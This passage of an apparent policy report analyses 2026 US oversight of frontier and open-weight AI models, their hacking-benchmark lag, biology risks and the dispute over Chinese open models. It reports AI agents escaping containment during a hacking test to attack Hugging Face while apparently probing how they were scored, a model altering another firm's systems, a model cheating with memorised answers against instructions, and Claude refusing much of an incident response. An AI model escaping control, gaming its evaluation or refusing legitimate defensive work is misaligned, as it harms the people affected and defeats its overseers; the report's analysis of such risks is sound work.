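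CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI scheduled the public release for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that a White House official denied the government had cleared it, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight after refusing a request. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the voluntary route.

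The GPT-5.6 episode is better evidence than the Anthropic one that the administration was reacting to what the models could do. Anthropic was already on a Pentagon blacklist, so the June letter could be read as part of a wider quarrel. OpenAI had no such quarrel and had been showing officials the model for a month. The government still asked for a delay, even though OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below its highest danger level for hacking.

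The US government will therefore delay a release because of what a model can do, even under a president who opposes regulation. In both cases, though, it dealt with an American company that officials could contact directly and that still controlled the model. Anthropic could comply within hours because it controlled every copy its customers used. If it had published the weights, the same letter could at most have stopped further distribution.

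The restrictions also made open-weight models more attractive to some customers. Dawn quotes founders who began to consider them as insurance against losing access to closed models. It also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June. Most of that period came before the restrictions, and closed models were also getting more expensive, so the figures don't show how much of the drop the restrictions caused.

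### The framework of 4 August

On 4 August, officials presented the voluntary review framework to staff from the leading AI companies. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know its contents only through people who attended the meeting or heard about it.

By their account, a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. In the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) adds that the model must be American and that "state of the art" refers to performance on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. His sources expected the framework to apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not to Meta or SpaceX.

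A source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said nobody at the briefing got a clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The June order lets officials keep the benchmarks classified, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model counts.

Even without the exemption, the phrase "state of the art" could leave out dangerous open-weight models. Taken literally, it compares a model with its rivals rather than with a fixed threshold for dangerous capability. An open-weight model that matched Fable 5 three months later could be just as useful to an attacker but no longer be state of the art. NTIA had recommended fixed thresholds in 2024, which would have avoided this problem.

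Developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before release. Officials asked for versions close to launch. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it during the review.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption for open-weight models. The framework also includes a clause saying that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The clause protects models already released but offers no assurance about unreleased ones.

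National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross came closest to explaining the exemption for open models in public. He told a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, gave Axios a different explanation, saying that voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Nvidia and other companies had also campaigned against restrictions on open models, in a dispute mainly about Chinese ones.

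Not all of these explanations suggest that the exemption will last. A government that wants to support American open models has a reason to keep exempting them, but one that only found voluntary review unsuitable for Chinese developers could regulate them in another way. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models as capable as Mythos risky, China won't want them to be open either.

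### Whether the exemption makes sense

The obvious objection is that the framework covers closed models but leaves out open-weight ones, which a company can't withdraw after release. If a reviewer misses a flaw in a closed model, its developer can still fix the model or switch it off, as Anthropic did. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either to copies that people have already downloaded.

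In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a ban on open models but thinks they should face the same safety review as closed ones. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during testing because of a contractor's error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting version 1.2 from the tests that apply to version 1.1 just because its weights will be public.

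Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer. Testing the open model with its refusals removed would be a better answer, since an attacker would use that version.

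The other reply is that a voluntary review could make American open developers less competitive. It would cover Meta, Nvidia or Reflection but not Moonshot, which has no reason to seek Washington's goodwill. American open developers already trail Moonshot, and a 30-day wait could put them further behind without keeping any Chinese model from American users.

This is a strong argument against reviewing open models under the August framework as it stands. It is weaker against MacCarthy's proposal, which would make compliance a condition of access to the American market and enforce it through Hugging Face and the cloud companies. He accepts that offshore hosts could not be covered without international cooperation, including with China. But his proposal would make a voluntary review much closer to a licence.

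The exemption may not help all the companies it covers. Some open developers told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could voluntarily submit a model for review. They worried that customers would prefer closed products that appeared to have government approval. If that happens, some open developers may ask for a review, which would make it easier for officials to extend the framework.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

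On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It provides for internal controls on models during training and deployment, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to act on the audits. It has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

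Neither Baker Botts nor Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentions any provision on publishing weights. But two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, publish open-weight models, and the commitments appear to apply to companies rather than to closed models alone. The controls during training could therefore cover a model that Meta or Nvidia later publishes, though monitoring during deployment could not cover copies that other people run. Moonshot, Alibaba and smaller American open-weight developers such as Reflection did not sign.

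The signatories met administration officials again on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also promised a timetable by the end of December for technical controls that keep models from entering other systems unexpectedly. The statement as quoted doesn't mention open weights, so Meta's and Nvidia's auditors will still have to decide how these controls apply to models that the companies intend to release openly.

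## How close open-weight models are to the capabilities governments fear

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, came close to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only four months earlier. There is much less evidence on biological weapons, and closed models carried out the year's best-known AI break-in. A government that wanted to ban open-weight releases could cite strong test results but would have more trouble showing that the models had harmed anyone.

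### The lag in hacking ability

Testers measure how far a new open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding the closed model that scored about as well and counting the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, published its first such estimate in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

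AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks require a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest require ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and V4-Pro did about as well as the older Opus 4.5.

AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading closed model for hacking. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag.

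CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, made its own comparisons in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and in an earlier evaluation of V4-Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. Its researcher Barry used a similar index for hacking alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

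| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General ability | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
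| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI, in The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |

The lag has shortened since 2025, but its size depends on the test. Both models in AISI's study were further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI gives the long-attack result less weight because it rests on fewer tests, and because a model can get stuck if it lacks either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

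The two estimates of GLM-5.3's lag behind closed models, four months and six or seven months, may differ less than they seem to. Closed models improved abruptly in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. April was four months before GLM-5.3's release, and January or February was six or seven months before it. A model that scored only slightly below Mythos Preview could therefore look several months further behind, because the closest match would be a model from before the jump.

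Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, which matters to an attacker who can try many times. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help at a step where the model succeeds one time in twenty, but not at a step it can't do at all.

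### Testing a forecast on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should have reached the level of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, so with the same lag an open-weight model should match it between January and April 2027.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July, a month before the first of those windows opened. CAISI and AISI tested it jointly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score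 depends on how many milestones it reaches, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target.

Kimi K3 fell short, as the forecast implied. It ran code of its choice on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Still, one of its ten runs completed the whole attack. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own if someone gave it initial access.

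GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. On 14 August, Zhipu said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay. Zhipu then published the weights under a permissive licence.

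| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Closed | 57% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Open | 21% or 24% | CAISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | June | Closed | 78% | Reported at Zhipu's launch of GLM-5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Open | 54% | Reported at Zhipu's launch of GLM-5.3 |

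The launch figures come from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Testers set up the benchmark differently, as the two scores for GLM-5.2 show, so the three-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview means little. The rise from Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3 is much too large for differences in setup to explain.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own comparison. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference of six could easily be chance. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers and officials come to see open ones as dangerous, but on this point its results agree with Zhipu's own.

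So an open-weight model reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview at writing exploits in the first month of the forecast's window. The evidence is weaker for long attacks. The Straits Times reported that Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

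Part of GLM-5.3's score may also come from memorised answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code in other tests, even though Irregular had told it not to. ExploitBench uses publicly known flaws, so the training data of any recent model, open or closed, could include some of the answers.

But memory can't account for everything. Kumari reported that GLM-5.3, working with Anthropic's researchers, found previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a working exploit. In October, researchers at Epoch AI gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into exploits for six Firefox releases, and that each exploit worked after a single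 click and cost roughly $1,000 to make.

### The forecast for GPT-6 Astra

On 1 December AISI published a test result that shows what an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could do. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with much stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted route of attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

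AISI cautioned that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than it had intended. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But if the lag holds, people will be able to download a model with this ability one to five months after AISI published the result. A government that wanted to restrict such a model before release would have to write the rule in that time.

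The forecast could be wrong for several reasons. AISI calculated the lag from open-weight models that matched closed ones released before the jump in April, and warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce that jump. GLM-5.3 suggests that one developer largely did for exploit writing, but one success is weak evidence that another will follow by April 2027. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra may be harder to copy. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, as some American companies claim, tighter control over access to closed models could also lengthen the lag.

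Developers might also match GPT-6 Astra but not release the weights. Zhipu's delay lasted only two weeks, but it shows that a Chinese company will hold back weights because of what a model can do. Alibaba has kept the weights of its newest flagship private. If others do the same, published models will fall further behind even if Chinese laboratories keep pace.

Open-weight models could also catch up sooner than forecast. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them because it didn't tune its setup to get the best from them. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is shorter than the low end of AISI's range. Counted from GPT-6 Astra's release, 93 days would have ended in the first days of December.

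### Biological weapons

Biology is harder to judge, because a model's answers matter only if someone can put them into practice in a laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Those tests don't show whether a beginner would get further in the laboratory with a model than with a search engine.

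Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of that question with models available in mid-2025 and found no significant effect on their main measure of success. Opponents of restrictions can fairly cite this trial, since it measured what people achieved rather than what a model could write. But a null result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and the models are now old. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so people can already download a model more advanced than those in the trial. Repeating the trial with a current open-weight model would be far more informative, and if it found a large benefit to beginners, the case for restricting open weights would be stronger.

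In CAISI's tests of biology safeguards, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results provide little evidence of how much a real attacker would gain.

Other weapons have had even less public testing. Anthropic tested open-weight models on simulated tasks in intelligence work and weapons development, and its *Frontier Red Team* page places them between its mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos models. AISI's estimates apply only to hacking, and AISI warns against extending them to anything else.

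### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were agents taking a test of hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The models were closed, and OpenAI had full control over who could use them.

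Keeping the weights private did not prevent this attack, but it let OpenAI contain the agents once it found them. The incident is good evidence that governments need rules for testing closed models, but it provides little evidence about the danger of publishing weights.

Governments can learn more from the incident about the benefits of open-weight models, because Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate it after Claude refused much of the work. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls that overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

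A supporter of restrictions could answer that Hugging Face needed a closed model that would cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their most capable hacking models, and a company that had registered beforehand might not have needed GLM-5.2. But registration only helps organisations that expect an attack and pass the vetting. GLM-5.2 required no application, and a defender can run it without sending evidence of a break-in to another company.

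Both closed and open-weight models have found software flaws on a large scale. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Zhipu has published a list of 2,436 it found in 269 open-source projects, eWeek reported. Both figures are the companies' own counts, and a flaw still has to be fixed after it is found. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that even a published fix can help attackers until users receive the update.

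### Tracing harm to an open-weight model

Models that people run themselves are already clearly linked to one grave harm, the sexual abuse images that NTIA noted in 2024. A rule for the most capable language models would not stop these images, because people make them with much smaller models.

Governments base the case for banning open-weight releases on the risk of mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks. AISI's and CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 describe no real victims of either. These assessments are laboratory tests, so they don't rule out that someone has used an open-weight model in a serious attack, and such use would be difficult to detect.

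With a closed model, the developer's records can connect an attack to an account. Anthropic says it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents that affected outsiders. It says it then found a fourth, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. The company discovered its models' intrusions months later only because it had kept the transcripts.

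No developer has such records for a model that an attacker runs privately. Investigators would have to find the weights on a seized computer, get a confession, or trace machines the attacker rented. An attacker would likely rent machines to run the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers. A cloud company would know who paid for the machines, but not necessarily what the model did on them.

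This difference distorts the public record. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two cases of attackers using AI throughout a hacking campaign, and both are known because Anthropic documented misuse of its own model. Saxe expects criminals to value open-weight models because they can run them in private. If he is right, outsiders will be least likely to link an attack to a model when that model is open-weight. Agents from American companies have escaped their operators' control, and Reuters found no evidence that agents built on Chinese models had done the same. That is mildly reassuring, but the American cases became known partly because the companies searched their own records and disclosed what they found.

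### What nobody has measured

None of these studies compares open-weight models with the closed models attackers can actually use, as NTIA's marginal-risk test requires. AISI and CAISI tested closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. That is the right way to measure a lag in ability, but attackers don't get closed models in that condition. Ordinary customers could not use Mythos Preview at all, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. An open-weight model that is four months behind may therefore be the most capable hacking tool a criminal can get.

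Open-weight models add less to the danger if skilled attackers can regularly break closed models' safeguards. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude. However, Anthropic ran those tests and makes Claude, and in June another company had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

A useful trial would have two equally skilled groups attack a network with defenders on duty, using different tools. One group would have an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and the other would have closed models sold to the public and free hacking software such as Metasploit. AISI did not measure how much the models in its Zero Energy test could help a human attacker, and neither of its simulated networks had anyone defending it.

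Officials may not wait for such a trial. Test scores alone would probably not meet NTIA's standard of significant evidence, but the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 based on an unpublished evaluation. An administration willing to treat an open-weight model the same way would already have more public evidence about GLM-5.3 than it released about Fable 5.

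## The summer 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

The Trump administration came closest to banning Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. For about three weeks officials discussed blacklisting Chinese developers, imposing sanctions on them and forbidding American cloud companies to do business with them, but then backed off. By early December the administration had acted against Chinese companies over chips and trade secrets, but apparently not against any model developer for distillation or for publishing weights.

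### The measures that failed in 2025

Some officials had wanted restrictions before K3 existed. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four measures that the administration weighed in 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director considered a public advisory about threats from Chinese laboratories. It would have discouraged American companies from using their models without forbidding it.
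- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.
- In the summer, Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

The hosting order would probably have had the largest effect. Tests can't rule out every hidden behaviour in a model, so no cloud company could honestly give the guarantee, and a careful one would have stopped offering Chinese models. The order would have been a de facto ban through liability, as open-weight developers had feared SB 1047 would be.

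According to Axios, officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all four ideas. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (June 2026) gives a different account of the Entity List. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the list in 2025, but the Commerce Department never published the entries. Kessler, the department's head of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared escalating tensions with Beijing.

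Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and they may describe different stages of the same process. The public record supports part of the Reuters account. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. If the committee did approve blacklisting DeepSeek, the department could put this into effect by publishing that decision.

### From Kimi K3 to the retreat

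Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Only Beijing could have stopped the release in those eleven days, so all the American proposals concerned companies that dealt with Moonshot or used its models.

On 20 July Axios reported that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had resisted the earlier measures, had left, and officials who worried about national security had more influence. The next day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which added to the alarm about hacking.

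On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on an industrial scale. He said that Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection and had reached export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed the White House's account (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

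Within hours of Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when distillation becomes theft. He named no company to be punished and set no deadline.

The administration began to narrow its plans within days. Tech Brew's *An open and not so shut debate* reported that by 27 July officials were looking for ways to curb distillation without stifling innovation, and that insiders thought regulation more likely than a blanket ban. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific models.

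In early August the New York Times reported that the administration had backed away from intervention, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had spent weeks debating the matter with Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist, a ban on business between American cloud companies and the Chinese developers, limits on which models federal agencies could use, and new Commerce rules. Officials now wanted to make American models more competitive instead.

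The following table also includes a disclosure duty that came up in November.

| Option | Degree | Who backed or discussed it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entries for developers, 2025 and 2026 | 3, covering what Americans send | An interagency committee in 2025; Bessent in 2026 | Kessler held back for fear of escalation |
| Security advisory, 2025 | Below 1, because it was only advice | National Security Agency; National Cyber Director's office | Officials wary of regulation killed it |
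| Order making hosts liable, 2025 | 4 | The White House | The same officials killed it |
| Supply-chain rules, 2025 | 3 or 4, depending on the text | Commerce Department | The same officials killed them |
| Sanctions, 2026 | 3, possibly covering dealings in both directions | Bessent | Not used over distillation |
| Ban on cloud companies' business with developers, 2026 | 3 or 4, depending on the text | Discussed by Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick | Shelved after industry protests |
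| Bans on specific models, 2026 | 4 | White House officials | None by early December |
| Limits on federal use, 2026 | 2 | Discussed by Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick | Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies |
| Duty to disclose use of Chinese models, November 2026 | 1 | Treasury; White House science office | Still under discussion |

The effect of the cloud option would have depended on its wording. A ban on doing business with Moonshot might not have stopped American companies from hosting K3, because they can run a downloaded copy without a contract with the developer. But it would have stopped American cloud companies from renting computing power to Moonshot to train its next model. The Commerce Department moved against part of that trade in November.

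Zhipu's case shows that Axios overstated the effect of an Entity List designation when it wrote that listing Chinese laboratories would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license".

### Theft, user security and dangerous capability

Officials gave several reasons for acting against Chinese models. Each would justify a different rule, but press accounts often did not distinguish between them. For example, Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, described a ban as a way to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident and keep America's lead.

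#### Theft of American technology

Kratsios and Bessent relied mainly on accusations of theft. Kratsios distinguished theft from openness, writing that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* interprets this as a distinction between small or authorised projects and large ones that use fraudulent accounts, evade detection or break a company's terms.

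Distillation itself is legal and common, as Reuters notes in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found researchers describing it openly. In one paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of harvesting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. These are Anthropic's own counts, and it competes with the developers it accuses.

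Moonshot says K3 improved because of changes to its architecture. The dates are some evidence that distilling Fable 5 can't explain most of K3's ability. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and switched it off from 12 to 30 June, so Moonshot had at most a few weeks to collect its answers before announcing K3. That left little time to influence pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, but it could have been enough to affect post-training, which refines how the model performs particular tasks. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models.

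There is better evidence that distillation matters to Chinese developers in general. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from 26 November, cites a person familiar with Zhipu who said American safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's GLM-5.5. Those safeguards would hardly have delayed a developer that did not need American outputs. Sources still disagree about how much distillation contributes. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

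A rule against theft would apply to a Chinese company that kept its distilled model closed, but not to an open-weight model whose developer had trained it honestly. Stout emphasizes this distinction, noting that the government's own allegations concern fraudulent access and smuggled chips rather than open weights. He thinks the owner of the original model should stop the copying, because it can see the accounts, payments and query patterns.

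He gives too little weight to what happens after a theft. A court or a trade partner can press a company to stop selling a closed copy, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have downloaded. That is a reason to act sooner against a thief who plans to publish the weights, but it doesn't justify restricting developers who haven't stolen anything.

#### Security risk to users

A second reason was that Chinese models might harm the companies using them. One of Axios' sources described a push inside the government to draw attention to possible backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a developer or attacker could trigger later. The security advisory and the hosting order of 2025 addressed this kind of risk.

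Running a Chinese model on American machines removes part of the risk, because the user's data need not go to China. Airbnb says it uses a limited number of Chinese models, all open and run through approved American providers, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, says risks remain even when a company runs the model itself. He is right that moving the weights doesn't remove a hidden behaviour. That is a reason to inspect models, but it isn't evidence that any particular one has a backdoor.

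The government hadn't followed its own warnings consistently. Reuters found in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

This reason depends on distrust of the developer, or of the government that can pressure it. It would apply to a Chinese chatbot app and probably to an American product built on Chinese weights, such as Cursor's Composer 2, but not to American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

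#### Dangerous capability

The third reason was that an attacker could use a model to break into computer systems. A model's usefulness to an attacker depends on what it can do, whoever trained it, so if a Chinese model's hacking ability justified a ban, the same ability in Meta's Muse Glimmer would justify one too. Only this reason supports a general rule that also covers American open models. A rule against theft could affect an American developer that had copied a competitor, but it wouldn't affect the others.

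This reason applied only weakly to K3. On 23 July, the day after Bessent's threat, the American and British testing institutes reported that the model was well behind the leading closed models at hacking. The reason would have applied much more strongly to Zhipu's GLM-5.3, but that model came out in August, after the administration had backed off and exempted open models from its review, and no public American restriction followed.

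Because they based their case on theft, officials could threaten Moonshot and still say that they supported open models. Their opponents had already accepted part of the argument. The industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) said that unlawful extraction from closed models raised "legitimate concerns" and asked for targeted rules.

### Why the administration backed off

Industry protest is the explanation for the administration's change of course with the most direct evidence. The New York Times, citing more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, reported that the administration changed course after an outcry from Silicon Valley. The companies' public campaign and the first reports of a narrower plan came within days of Bessent's threat, which fits this explanation. But industry officials have a reason to credit their own campaign. Officials had also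 killed four similar measures in 2025, when the public didn't know about them, so part of the resistance came from inside the government. David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI chief but still advised Trump, opposed restrictions throughout July.

Chinese leader Xi Jinping was also due to visit in September, and industry officials told the New York Times that they expected no hard measures before then. Kessler's reluctance to list Chinese companies makes their expectation plausible. Yet the planned visit evidently didn't protect every Chinese product. The White House banned Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots in late July, according to a Reuters report quoted in The Week's *AI*. Few American companies were likely to depend on such robots, but many already depended on Chinese models.

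If the visit had been the main obstacle to punishing Moonshot, the administration could have acted once it ended. It had not done so by mid-October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the administration had put no developer on the Entity List over distillation. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, so the administration still had a diplomatic reason to wait. But it imposed other hard measures between the two meetings, and one took effect on the last day of the Shenzhen summit. Diplomacy may therefore explain a delay but doesn't explain well why officials chose other targets.

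There is much less evidence that doubts about enforcement caused the retreat. Stout argued on 23 July that officials could not control files that people copy freely around the world, and a coalition of start-ups told the administration that restrictions would not stop the models from spreading. Both were outsiders, and officials did not cite enforcement as the reason in their own accounts. They had mostly discussed measures against cloud companies and developers, which would be easier to enforce than a ban on downloads.

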